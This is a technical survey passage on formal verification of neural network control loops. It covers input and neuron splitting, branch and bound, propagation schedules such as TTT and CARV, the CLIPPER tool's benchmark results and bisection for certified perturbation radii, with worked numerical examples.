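The simulations only guide the splitting, and the final result still covers every piece. If they miss an extreme, the computation may take longer or the enclosure may be looser, but the result is still sound. In two seconds on a small ReLU network, this method produced 280 pieces, and its enclosure had 1.8% more area than the true output set. Choosing the worst piece first removed at least 79% of the error of the older guided method, which used the same CROWN bounds without this greedy choice.

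Greedy selection isn't always more accurate than the older method. In the test with 100 analyses and two inputs, the older method had a smaller error for the box around the outputs (0.012, against 0.053 for greedy selection) but a larger error for their convex hull (0.11 against 0.067). On a much deeper network, greedy selection was better for every shape.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* extends the greedy method to closed loops. The extended method simulates whole trajectories and stops refining a piece of the initial set only if its enclosure lies inside the box around the simulated states at every time step. Otherwise it bisects the piece and recomputes the entire run for both halves. The user can limit the number of runs or the total time.

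Greedy splitting is designed to tighten the enclosure as a whole, which may be more than a proof needs. If the enclosure is loose on a side facing away from the unsafe region, the method will still spend time tightening that side.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits only the pieces that the verifier has not yet proved safe. alpha-beta-CROWN keeps a stack of these pieces, computes bounds for a batch of them, discards those the bounds prove safe, and bisects the rest. It also searches the smaller pieces for real violations, which can be easier to find there.

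The saving depends on the shape of the difficult region. Suppose a proof with four uncertain variables needs pieces with one eighth of the original side length. A uniform grid would contain 4,096 of them. If only one corner of the set is difficult, three bisections per variable isolate it, and the verifier analyses 25 boxes in total. If the difficult region runs along a whole face of the box, 512 of the small pieces touch it and the verifier must analyse them all. In the worst case, every piece needs splitting, and bisecting down to N pieces takes 2N − 1 analyses, about twice as many as going straight to the final grid.

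The verifier also has to choose which side to bisect. Li and colleagues describe two common rules. The simpler one bisects the longest side. The other uses the linear lower bound a·x + b that the verifier has already computed for the piece, and bisects the variable with the largest value of

|aᵢ| × (width of the range of xᵢ).

If x₁ has a range of width 2 and a coefficient of 0.1, and x₂ has a range of width 0.5 and a coefficient of 3, the longest-side rule splits the set along x₁. The second rule splits it along x₂, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is larger than 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Switching an angle from degrees to radians can change which side is longest, but it doesn't affect the second rule's result.

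Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule but say that it doesn't always improve the bound. One reason is that a variable with a large coefficient affects the bound strongly but can cause little approximation error. For example, if the function is exactly linear in x₂, halving the range of x₂ doesn't change the worst bound unless it also tightens the approximation of other terms.

Recursive splitting needs a stopping rule, because a false property or an error that doesn't shrink with the pieces would keep it running forever. The usual rule is a time limit. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which computes the states from which a system could enter a given region, instead limits the number of pieces and doesn't split pieces below a minimum volume.

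CORA can also split the initial set recursively, and in the 2026 competition it needed this for one of the two navigation controllers.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

A verifier can also split on whether a chosen ReLU neuron is active, as exact star-set methods do. The number of cases doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so this kind of splitting can work for networks with many inputs.

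Star sets store the resulting constraint, but linear bound propagation has no place for it. Suppose the verifier wants the minimum of F(x) = x over [−1, 1] in the case where a neuron with input x is active, so x ≥ 0. If it ignores the constraint, it obtains −1. But for any β ≥ 0, the constraint implies that

x ≥ x − βx,

and with β = 1 the right-hand side is zero everywhere. The bound rises from −1 to 0, which is exact. beta-CROWN adds one such multiplier β for every neuron it splits and adjusts them all by gradient steps. A poor choice of β gives a loose bound but never a false one.

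Testing a split on every neuron would take too long, so verifiers rank the neurons with a quick estimate of how much splitting each one would improve the bounds. By default, alpha-beta-CROWN then computes actual bounds for a short list of the top candidates and splits the best one.

In a control loop, the same neuron can be active at one control step and inactive at the next, so each step needs its own decision. Fifty undecided neurons at each of 20 steps give 1,000 possible splits. These splits also do not reduce errors in the plant model, except where fixing the sign narrows the set of states.

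### Running pieces in parallel

With enough processors, the elapsed time for a grid approaches that of its slowest piece. Linear bound propagation runs particularly well on graphics processors, and Li and colleagues report that one can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Enclosing a continuous plant is harder to move to this hardware. CROWN-Reach, for example, can bound the network on a graphics processor but computes its Taylor models on ordinary processor cores.

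Each time the sides of a set are halved, the work grows by a factor of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of uncertain variables, while parallel hardware only divides the time by a constant. With 64 cores, one halving adds almost no time for up to six uncertain variables, but with twelve the analysis still takes 64 times as long.

### Three benchmarks from 2026

The 2026 competition report by Sasaki and colleagues lists the number of pieces for several benchmarks. The last column divides the total time by that number. This average is not the computing time of one piece if the tool analysed several in parallel.

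| Benchmark and tool | Pieces | Result | Time | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU: CORA | no split reported | verified | 9.0 s | |
| TORA, ReLU: CROWN-Reach | 12 | verified | 2.9 s | 0.24 s |
| TORA, ReLU: JuliaReach | 240 | verified | 66 s | 0.27 s |
| Quadrotor: CORA | no split reported | verified | 33 s | |
| Quadrotor: CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | verified | 3,466 s | 3.4 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust": CORA | no split reported | unknown | 5.6 s | |
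| Double pendulum, "less robust": CROWN-Reach | 225 | verified | 67 s | 0.30 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust": JuliaReach | 72 | verified | 825 s | 11.5 s |

On TORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach took almost the same time per piece, so nearly all of the difference in their total times comes from the number of pieces. CROWN-Reach split only the cart's position and velocity, into 4 × 3 = 12 pieces. JuliaReach split all four variables, into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 pieces, and its developers say that the approximation error is hard to control with this network. Each JuliaReach piece is between 0.02 and 0.033 wide in every variable. That is about the size of the whole initial set in the two TORA problems with other controllers, which JuliaReach verified without splitting in about 0.1 seconds each. A user can estimate how many pieces a problem needs by finding the largest set that the tool handles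 without splitting, then calculating how many sets of that size cover the full initial set.

For the quadrotor, JuliaReach could prove the property only for an initial set with one hundredth of the required side length in each of six variables. Covering the full set would take 10¹² boxes of that size, and verifying them at 10 seconds each would take about 300,000 years. Somewhat larger boxes might also have worked, but the number of boxes would have to fall by many orders of magnitude for splitting to be practical.

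CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor using 1,024 pieces. It split each position variable into eight parts and one velocity into two, and left the other two velocities unsplit. Splitting all six variables into eight would have produced 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days at the same rate. CORA, which used polynomial zonotopes and reported no splitting, was still much faster than CROWN-Reach. When a problem has many uncertain variables, using a more expressive set can therefore be more effective than splitting a simpler one into a thousand pieces.

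CORA's settings were not tight enough for the double pendulum. Of the two tools that verified it, JuliaReach used fewer pieces but took 38 times as long on each, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹. The tools also divided the variables differently. CROWN-Reach split each angle into five and each angular velocity into three, while JuliaReach split each angle into two, one velocity into three, and the other into six. Both grids were sufficient, so neither shows which variables matter most.

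JuliaReach ran its TORA pieces one after another. If it did the same for the double pendulum, running the pieces in parallel on the competition server's 64 cores could greatly shorten both run times. With perfect parallelism and pieces of equal difficulty, 240 TORA pieces would take four rounds, or about 1.1 seconds. The 72 double-pendulum pieces would take two rounds, or about 23 seconds. Both times would be shorter than CROWN-Reach's.

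### Splitting again during the run

Splitting the initial set helps less in long runs when most of the enclosure's width comes from disturbances and approximation errors. Suppose that at step 40 these contribute 0.4 to the width and the initial set contributes 0.1. If the 0.4 stays the same, splitting the initial set into 16 pieces reduces the enclosure's width for each piece only from 0.5 to about 0.41. Splitting the enclosure itself into 16 at step 40 gives pieces about 0.03 wide.

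A late split also repeats less work. In a run of 50 steps, splitting the initial set into 16 pieces takes 800 step computations. Splitting at step 40 instead takes 200, with 40 before the split and 160 after it. But variables that started at fixed values may be uncertain by then, so the quadrotor would have twelve variables to split instead of six.

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) divides the state space again at every time step. It bounds the network with CROWN on a uniform grid, then subdivides further to enclose the plant's motion, so the user can refine the second subdivision without bounding the network again for every small piece. The pieces stay small even if the reachable set grows, but a verifier that merges them into one box before dividing again reintroduces the wrapping effect.

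### How CLIPPER splits

CLIPPER, a tool from September 2026, chooses during the run which variable to split and at which time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes it as branch and bound on the whole control loop. It starts from OvertPoly's grid bounds for the plant and places one linear function below each nonlinear term and one above it. Linear bound propagation can process these functions together with the network, so CLIPPER needs no mixed-integer solver.

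For x² on [0, 2] with grid points 0, 1 and 2, valid lower values at the grid points are x² − 0.25 and valid upper values are x². With slope 2, the linear bounds are 2x − 1.25 and 2x, a band 1.25 wide. If CLIPPER splits the interval at 1, the bounds on [0, 1] are x − 0.25 and x, a band only 0.25 wide. The remaining width comes from the grid's error, so further splitting doesn't narrow the band unless the grid also becomes finer.

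CLIPPER can split the state or fix the sign of a neuron at any step. It uses gradients to estimate how much each option would improve the bound, then picks the best one. After a split at an intermediate step, it starts a new analysis of the remaining steps from each piece, and the proof succeeds when every piece passes.

### CLIPPER's benchmark results

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, all converted to discrete time by taking one straight-line step per control step:

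next state = x + (rate of change at x) × δ.

The table leaves out two navigation problems, both of which CLIPPER and CORA solved, with CORA faster. Times are in seconds, a dash means an inconclusive result, and "n/a" means the tool doesn't support the problem. An asterisk marks specifications that are false in discrete time, and the time listed for these is the time taken to compute the sets.

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
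|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 12 | 10 | – | 60.4 |
| TORA, ReLU | 0.7 | 562 | 6.1 | – | 2.0 |
| TORA, sigmoid* | 0.3 | n/a | 12.7 | 0.8 | 17.3 |
| TORA, tanh* | 0.1 | n/a | 8.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 3,941 | – | – | 13.3 |
| Single pendulum* | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 14.6 | n/a | 61.1 | – | – |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | n/a | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | – | n/a | – | – | – |
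| Spacecraft docking | – | n/a | – | – | – |

Counting the navigation problems, CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12, CORA 8, immrax 7, and OvertPoly and CROWN-Reach 4 each. CLIPPER was also faster than OvertPoly on every problem that OvertPoly supports.

These results are for different systems from those in the competition. Three of the specifications marked as false, for the single pendulum and the two smaller TORA controllers, hold in continuous time, where CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified them.

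The published description of the TORA problem with ReLU also contains an inconsistency. With the one-second step it lists, the cart's position is between −2.9 and −2.4 after three steps from every initial state, before the control input has had time to affect it. This violates the limit of ±2, yet four of the tools in the table certified the problem. The experiments therefore probably used a shorter step.

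The other tools' times depend on how well those tools adapted to discrete time. CROWN-Reach has no discrete mode, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code. They found that their first, uniform settings for CORA had inflated its volumes, so they repeated those runs with settings based on CORA's competition scripts. CLIPPER ran on a workstation with a graphics processor.

CORA gave the smallest final volume on six problems and CLIPPER on two. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the type of set each tool uses. CLIPPER reports every reachable set as an axis-aligned box, which accumulates wrapping error when the set rotates, while CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate. In their view, this is probably why CORA did better on the unicycle and navigation problems, in which a vehicle changes its heading. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes longer.

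They attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control to computation that grows with the number of variables and the size of the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA took only 5.2 seconds to verify attitude control in continuous time at the 2026 competition.

### What the two ablations measure

Akinwande and colleagues also varied individual parts of CLIPPER. They first compared CLIPPER's linear bounds with two alternatives that break a term such as v cos θ into simpler operations and bound each one. For this comparison, they measured the unicycle's set at step 15, without any splitting.

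| Bounds for the plant | Volume | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER's own | 4.07·10⁻⁶ | 12.4 s |
| Separate operations, OVERT bounds | 1.23·10⁻⁶ | 88.3 s |
| Separate operations, CROWN bounds | 1.21·10⁻⁶ | 88.0 s |

The alternatives are about 3.3 times tighter by volume but take seven times as long. Since the unicycle has four variables, this makes the sides about 26% shorter on average. The experiment doesn't test whether CLIPPER could have become as tight by using the other 76 seconds for splits.

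The second experiment compares splitting at any step with splitting only the initial set. Both versions continued until they had 96 pieces.

| Benchmark | Splits at any step | Initial set only |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 108 s, volume 5.40·10⁻⁶ | 86 s, volume 7.39·10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | 2,619 s, volume 2.71·10⁻⁷ | 2,272 s, volume 4.53·10⁻⁷ |

Splitting at any step made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times tighter by volume and took 25% and 15% more time, respectively. Both gains are about 8% in average side length, a modest improvement that could still decide a close proof. On attitude control, splitting also went far beyond what a proof needs, since CLIPPER had certified that benchmark in 3.5 seconds.

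CLIPPER never split a neuron on any of these benchmarks. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were undecided in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant.

A separate test used an emergency braking system whose controller processes camera images with a neural network. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the system's two variables, distance and speed, into 10,000 cells and could neither prove nor disprove safety for 3,868 of them. Four further variables describe variation in the image and change at every control step, so dividing distance and speed more finely doesn't reduce the uncertainty they add. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of the open cells. A simple calculation of the longest possible braking distance, without any analysis of the network, was enough for 1,105 cells. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to need splits on the controller's neurons.

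## Choosing how many control steps to bound together

A verifier can gain precision by splitting sets into smaller ones or by enclosing the state less often. In concrete propagation, it encloses the state after every control step and starts the next step from that enclosure. In symbolic propagation, it treats several control steps as one function and encloses only the result. Symbolic propagation usually gives tighter sets but takes more time and memory, so the user has to decide how many steps to bound together and where in the run to do it.

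### A two-step example

A point has position p and velocity v, both initially in [−1, 1]. In each control step, the position becomes p + v and the velocity becomes v + u. The network has a single neuron:

u = 50 − ReLU(p + v + 50).

The neuron is active whenever p + v is above −50, as it is throughout this example. The input u then equals −(p + v), and the next velocity is −p. A verifier can represent an active neuron exactly, so any looseness comes from enclosing the state between steps.

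After one step, the position p + v lies in [−2, 2] and the velocity −p lies in [−1, 1]. For the second step, concrete propagation adds these two ranges and gets [−3, 3] for the position. Symbolic propagation adds the formulas:

(p + v) + (−p) = v,

which lies in [−1, 1]. The concrete range is three times too wide because the box has lost the dependency between position and velocity, which both contain the original p. Its upper bound of 3 pairs position 2, which requires p = 1, with velocity 1, which requires p = −1.

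The loss compounds with every step. After six steps each state is back where it started, so the true position lies in [−1, 1], but concrete propagation gives [−21, 21].

Zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models can carry such dependencies from one step to the next. The number of steps bounded together therefore matters most for tools that enclose the reachable set in a box after each computation, as many mixed-integer and CROWN-based verifiers do.

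### Why the computation grows

To bound k control steps together, the verifier needs k copies of the plant and the network. In a mixed-integer program, each copy adds its own binary variables. If each step adds m of them, the solver may have to examine up to 2^(km) cases. The smaller pendulum controller in *OVERT* has 50 hidden neurons, so a ten-step problem can have 500 binary variables for the network alone.

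Solvers rarely reach this worst case, but the growth can still be steep. Akinwande and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 20 on a version of the attitude-control benchmark with a ReLU network. OVERTVerify exceeded three hours of total computing time at three steps. OvertPoly, which uses simpler bounds for the plant, stayed below three hours at 20 steps, but its sets were then several orders of magnitude looser than OVERTVerify's.

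Symbolic propagation also needs a range for the state at each intermediate step, because the verifier approximates the plant's nonlinear functions over that range. OVERTVerify takes these ranges from one-step sets. If these sets are very loose, the approximations become loose too, and so does the symbolic result.

### When joint bounds are looser

Bounding steps together helps with only some methods. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) prove in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* that joint bounds are never looser than step-by-step bounds if the method solves an optimisation problem in which the constraints for different operations share no auxiliary variables. Any trajectory that satisfies the constraints of the joint problem also satisfies those of the step-by-step version, so the joint minimum cannot be lower. The proof uses the same approximation of each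 neuron in both versions.

Mixed-integer encodings and CROWN's backward passes meet this condition. For methods that propagate linear bounds forwards, Chen and colleagues could not find an equivalent problem of this kind. In their counterexample, which uses a ReLU network trained to imitate a two-variable oscillator, forward bounds over two steps were looser when computed jointly than when computed one step at a time. A user whose tool works forwards should compare both versions on a few steps before computing bounds over more.

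### Fixed schedules

*OVERT* combines the two kinds of propagation in a schedule that the user writes by hand. For example, the schedule [5, 10, 5] produces symbolic sets at steps 5, 15 and 20, each computed from the previous symbolic set, and uses one-step sets for the steps in between.

On the pendulum with the larger controller, computing one-step sets for 25 steps took less than four minutes, but the sets were too loose to prove the property. A schedule with symbolic sets at steps 10, 20 and 25 proved it in just under 12 minutes. On cruise control, symbolic sets at steps 20, 40 and 55 were only modestly tighter than one-step sets, because of the closed-loop system itself, according to the paper. The gain was also smaller for the largest TORA and car controllers. These problems were harder to solve, so the schedules bounded only five steps at a time.

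If the user only needs to know whether a safety property holds, the symbolic solver can search for a single trajectory that ends in the unsafe region, which is faster than computing the smallest and largest value of each state variable. If no such trajectory exists, the property holds at that step. For the largest TORA controller, this reduced the time from more than 18 hours to less than 9 minutes. The search also avoids the error introduced by enclosing the final states in a box. However, every new specification needs a new search, whereas a computed set can be checked against many specifications.

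### Schedules fitted to a time budget

Finding a good schedule by hand takes trial runs. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) instead lets the user set a time budget, and its algorithm chooses the schedule during the run.

1. In the search phase, it bounds one step from the initial set, then two steps from the initial set, then three, and so on.
2. After each computation, it multiplies the highest time per step so far by the total number of steps in the run. If the result is less than the remaining budget, the search continues.
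3. Otherwise it switches to the jump phase and covers the rest of the run in symbolic jumps of about the length reached.

Suppose a run has 20 steps and a budget of 100 seconds, and the first five computations take 1, 3, 6, 12 and 25 seconds. The fourth takes 3 seconds per step, which gives an estimate of 60 seconds for all 20 steps. The search continues because 78 seconds remain. After the fifth, the estimate is 100 seconds but only 53 remain, so the algorithm covers the other 15 steps in three jumps of five.

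If each jump also takes 25 seconds, the whole run takes 122 seconds and exceeds the budget. The estimate assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is too optimistic here. The algorithm limits such overruns by stopping the solver early, which loosens the bounds but keeps them valid.

The algorithm also keeps the jumps similar in length. With 14 steps left and a longest search of six steps, it uses jumps of 5, 5 and 4 instead of 6, 6 and 2, because a short last jump could leave the final set loose.

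The next table compares three schedules for a car model with two controllers. Sidrane and Tumova calculate error by dividing the total size of the sets by the total size of boxes around a million simulated trajectories, so an exact result would have an error of about 1 in both columns.

| Controller and schedule | Time | Error by volume | Error by side length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, one step at a time | 10.3 s | 37.7 | 1.88 |
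| 100 neurons, schedule from *OVERT* | 400 s | 4.90 | 1.31 |
| 100 neurons, TTT | 117 s | 3.89 | 1.28 |
| 200 neurons, one step at a time | 11.1 s | 37.9 | 1.85 |
| 200 neurons, schedule from *OVERT* | 378 s | 5.29 | 1.30 |
| 200 neurons, TTT | 131 s | 4.43 | 1.29 |

TTT was about three times as fast as the hand-written schedule and gave slightly tighter sets. On a pendulum and on TORA, it took 21% and 24% less time, with similar errors. Sidrane and Tumova tried several budgets and chose these runs because the results compared well with the hand-written schedules, so a user who tries only one budget may save less time. A larger budget usually gave tighter sets.

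### CARV: refining only when a check fails

Neither kind of schedule depends on the specification. But tightening a loose set wastes time if the set is far from every obstacle. Rober and How use this observation in their method, CARV (Constraint-Aware Refinement for Verification). The user sets a maximum horizon, the largest number of steps that CARV may bound together. At each control step, CARV works as follows.

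1. It computes the next set from the previous one by concrete propagation.
2. If the set satisfies the safety constraint, CARV moves on to the next step.
3. If not, CARV looks back through the earlier sets, up to the maximum horizon, for one that it computed symbolically. It recomputes the current set from there, and if the conflict remains, it tries the next symbolic set further back.
4. If this fails too, CARV rebuilds a chain of symbolic sets from the initial set to the current step. Counting back from the current step, the links are as long as the maximum horizon allows.
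5. If the rebuilt set still violates the constraint, CARV stops without a proof.

After a successful refinement, concrete propagation continues from the tighter set, so later steps benefit as well.

Rober and How first tested CARV on a double integrator whose position and velocity had to stay above fixed limits for 30 steps. With a maximum horizon of 15, the one-step sets first crossed a limit at step 5. CARV recomputed that set from the initial set, and the new set no longer crossed the limit. It completed the rest of the proof in the same way.

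### The ground robot over 52 steps

The harder test was a robot that moves at constant speed past two circular obstacles. Its state is its heading and two position coordinates, and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons controls how fast it turns. Rober and How compared four methods, using CROWN bounds and the same computer with 32 GB of memory for all of them. For the robot, the fixed schedule computed a symbolic set every 10 steps, and CARV's maximum horizon was also 10.

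| Method | Double integrator, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the initial set | verified, 20.8 s | verified, 540 s |
| Symbolic propagation from the initial set | verified, 29.4 s | out of memory |
| Fixed schedule | not verified, 1.8 s | not verified, 9.7 s |
| CARV | verified, 3.1 s | verified, 9.3 s |

For the robot, splitting required 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 pieces and 33,696 one-step computations, and it used all 32 GB of memory. Rober and How found this grid by trial and error. A guided method might have needed fewer pieces, so the 58-fold difference in time applies to this grid and not to splitting in general.

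Pure symbolic propagation produced sets as tight as those from splitting, but ran out of memory after 40 steps and 390 seconds. Rober and How estimate that all 52 steps would have taken 864 seconds. That is about 2.2 times as long for 1.3 times as many steps, which is close to cubic growth (1.3³ ≈ 2.2). Cubic growth is plausible because the method restarts from the initial set for every step, and CROWN needs backward passes from the neurons in every copy of the network.

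The fixed schedule took about as long as CARV, but two of its sets near the end of the run overlapped an obstacle. CARV used only one-step sets until step 35, where it met the second obstacle. It then rebuilt the chain. With a maximum horizon of 10, the rebuilt chain has symbolic sets at steps 5, 15, 25 and 35. The fixed schedule had symbolic sets at steps 30 and 40 and covered step 35 with five one-step computations.

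### Changing the maximum horizon

Rober and How repeated the robot experiment with horizons from 6 to 24. Both methods failed at 6 and 7 and succeeded at 8. Above 8, CARV succeeded at every horizon tested and the fixed schedule at none. CARV took longer at 6 and 7 than at the larger horizons because it kept refining before it failed.

The fixed schedule fails with a longer horizon, and continuing the two-step example to six steps shows how this can happen. Each row of the next table gives the half-width of the position's range, with one-step sets used for the steps between symbolic ones.

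| Steps bounded together | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True set | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4, then 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5, then 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 1 |

If the position must stay within ±4.5, only the schedule with three steps succeeds. With two, the symbolic sets span too few steps to stop the box from growing. With four or more, the set at the end of each block is tight, but the one-step sets inside the block have more time to grow. The same mechanism probably explains the robot's result, since a schedule with a horizon of 24 has up to 23 one-step sets in a row.

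CARV behaves differently because the horizon only caps how far back it can go. Its computation is the same for any maximum of three or more. Its set hits the limit at step 3, so it recomputes that set from the initial set and gets ±1. It then continues with one-step sets to step 6, where it recomputes from step 3.

### Does a larger maximum always work?

Rober and How observed that once CARV succeeded at some maximum horizon, it succeeded at every larger one they tested. They hope to prove that this always holds, but the six-step example contradicts it. If the position must lie within ±2 at step 6 and has no limit before then, CARV finds no conflict until step 6 and then has to rebuild the chain. Adding a step counter to the state turns the step-6 limit into an ordinary constraint.

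| Maximum horizon | Symbolic sets at steps | Position at step 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 and 6 | ±1 | verified |
| 4 | 2 and 6 | ±3 | not verified |
| 5 | 1 and 6 | ±1 | verified |
| 6 | 6 | ±1 | verified |

With a maximum of 4, the verifier encloses the state in a box at step 2, where a box fits the true set badly, while with a maximum of 3 it does so at step 3, where the true set is itself a box. The step at which the verifier encloses the state can therefore matter more than how often it does so. If a run fails at one maximum, it can help to try a few others, including smaller ones.

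The robot experiment is also narrow evidence for a rule, because it covers one network, one arrangement of obstacles and a system with only three state variables. It does support the weaker claim that CARV is much less sensitive to this setting than a fixed schedule is.

A further test on the same robot suggests that CARV's advantage does not depend on a lucky choice of obstacle size. Rober and How enlarged both obstacles, whose radii were originally 2.2 and 1.6, until each method failed.

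| Method | Largest increase in radius verified |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, horizon 8 | less than 0.002 |
| Splitting into 648 pieces | 0.11 |
| CARV, maximum horizon 10 | 0.20 |
| CARV, maximum horizon 24 | 0.29 |
| Best possible with boxes | 0.33 |

A larger maximum helped CARV when the problem was harder. CARV took less time on easier versions because it had fewer conflicts to resolve, while the time the other two methods took did not vary with difficulty.

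The size of the margin also matters because the proofs cover only the robot's positions at the control steps, and the robot moves 0.2 units between them. On a straight path between two safe points, it could cut up to 0.003 into the smaller obstacle. CARV's margin easily covers this, but the fixed schedule's does not.

### Later uses of the idea

The main extension of this approach so far is CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, which adds splitting. It uses one-step sets by default and computes a symbolic bound only for the step at which a check fails. If that bound is still too loose, CLIPPER can split the set, which CARV cannot do. The published ablations do not vary the number of steps bounded together, so they do not test Rober and How's rule on other systems.

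Some methods still use concrete propagation alone. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the same trade-off between computation and tightness and uses one-step bounds.

For a single safety condition, refinement triggered by a failed check is usually the best first choice, because easy parts of the run take almost no extra time. A schedule is better if the user wants to check several specifications later, because CARV leaves sets loose wherever the original constraint allowed it. With a schedule, the user can place symbolic sets at the steps where simulated trajectories come closest to a limit instead of spacing them evenly.

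## Finding the largest perturbation set that can be certified

A verifier that can't prove a property for the required set of initial states may still prove it for a smaller set. The user can then keep the specification fixed and look for the largest perturbation set that the verifier can certify, whether of initial states, measurement errors or disturbances. The result is also useful in design, where *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) proposes the largest tolerable input error as an interface between two tasks. The network must work correctly up to that error, and the sensors must keep the error below it.

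### Certified radius and violation radius

Suppose a single radius r determines the size of the perturbation set, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The set could be a box of half-width r around one initial state, or all measurement errors up to ±r. The certified radius is the largest r for which the verifier has returned "verified". The violation radius is the smallest r at which a search has found a real violation. The true limit, where the property stops holding, lies between them.

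Suppose the halving controller reads x + e instead of x, where the measurement error e is between −ε and ε. The next state is (x − e)/2. The specification requires every state in [−1, 1] to stay in [−1, 1] after one control step, and therefore forever. The largest magnitude the next state can have is (1 + ε)/2, so the true limit is ε = 1.

The straight-line approximation of each neuron encloses the next state in ±0.75(1 + ε), which stays within ±1 only up to ε = 1/3. CROWN with lower lines of slope 1 gives ±(0.5 + ε), so its certified radius is 0.5. Splitting on the sign of the network's input removes the approximation error and raises the certified radius to 1. The controller is the same in all three cases, so a small certified radius doesn't show that a controller is fragile.

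Searching for violations can also give an estimate far from the true limit. At ε = 1.1, violations occupy only 0.23% of the possible pairs of state and error, near two corners. A hundred random runs have about a 20% chance of finding one, while testing the four corners finds one immediately.

Part of the gap between the two radii therefore comes from the verifier's looseness (from 1/3 to 1 with straight lines), and the rest comes from incomplete search (from 1 upwards). On a real system, the user sees only the total gap. Tighter settings can raise the certified radius, and a better search or an inner enclosure can lower the violation radius. For example, alpha-beta-CROWN begins with a gradient search. According to Li and colleagues, this search starts from a large batch of points, moves each one towards a violation, and returns any point that leaves the allowed set. In *Verification of Neural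 Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) report that their attack on a neural controller found violations that exhaustive random simulation missed.

### Bisection

The usual way to find the certified radius is bisection.

1. Choose a radius L that the verifier has already certified, or zero, and a radius U at which it fails.
2. Run the verifier at the midpoint M = (L + U)/2.
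3. If the verdict is "verified", replace L with M. Otherwise, replace U with M.
4. Repeat until U − L is no larger than a chosen tolerance τ. L is then the certified radius.

The search takes log₂((U − L)/τ) runs, rounded up, where L and U have their initial values. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* describes the same search for a network without a plant.

In the measurement-error example with straight lines, L = 0, U = 1.6 and τ = 0.05 require log₂ 32 = 5 runs.

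| Run | ε | Enclosure of the next state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | ±1.35 | unknown |
| 2 | 0.4 | ±1.05 | unknown |
| 3 | 0.2 | ±0.90 | verified |
| 4 | 0.3 | ±0.975 | verified |
| 5 | 0.35 | ±1.01 | unknown |

The certified radius is 0.3. A second bisection simulates the corners instead of running the verifier. After another five rounds between 0.3 and 1.6, it gives a violation radius of 1.03.

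Failed runs often take the longest, because the verifier keeps splitting until it reaches its time limit. If a successful run takes one minute and the limit is ten minutes, the three failures among the five runs above take 30 of the 32 minutes. It can be quicker to start with a small radius, double it until the first failure, and bisect only the last interval.

Runs also become slower as the radius approaches the true limit, because the margin shrinks and the verifier needs smaller pieces. If the error falls with the square of the piece width, halving the margin requires 2^(n/2) times as many pieces for n uncertain variables, which is 4 times as many for four variables and 64 times as many for twelve. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses bisection to find such difficult cases, adjusting the perturbation size for each test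 image until the verifier has to split at least once.

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* uses mixed-integer optimisation to compute the perturbation bound for a network on its own, with the size of the perturbation as a variable. For a network in a control loop, the encoding would also have to include the plant at every control step.

### When a larger set succeeds and a smaller one fails

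If a system is safe from every state in a set, it is safe from every state in any subset. A certificate for one radius therefore covers all smaller radii, including any at which the verifier failed. Bisection also assumes that the verifier succeeds at every radius up to some threshold and fails at every radius above it. This can be false if the verifier adapts its settings to the set.

Suppose a tool divides [−r, r] into the fewest equal pieces that are at most 0.5 wide, then applies interval arithmetic to the halving controller without measurement error. With k pieces, the tool bounds the next state within ±r(0.5 + 1/k). The next state must lie within ±0.45.

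| Radius r | Pieces | Enclosure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 2 | ±0.44 | verified |
| 0.50 | 2 | ±0.50 | unknown |
| 0.52 | 3 | ±0.43 | verified |
| 0.56 | 3 | ±0.47 | unknown |

Bisection between 0 and 1 tests a radius of 0.5 first. The tool fails to certify it, so the search never tries a larger radius and ends near 0.45, although the tool can certify 0.54. Adaptive time steps and automatic choices of polynomial order can cause similar jumps. Time limits can too, because one radius may happen to lead to better splits than another, or the computer may be busier during one run.

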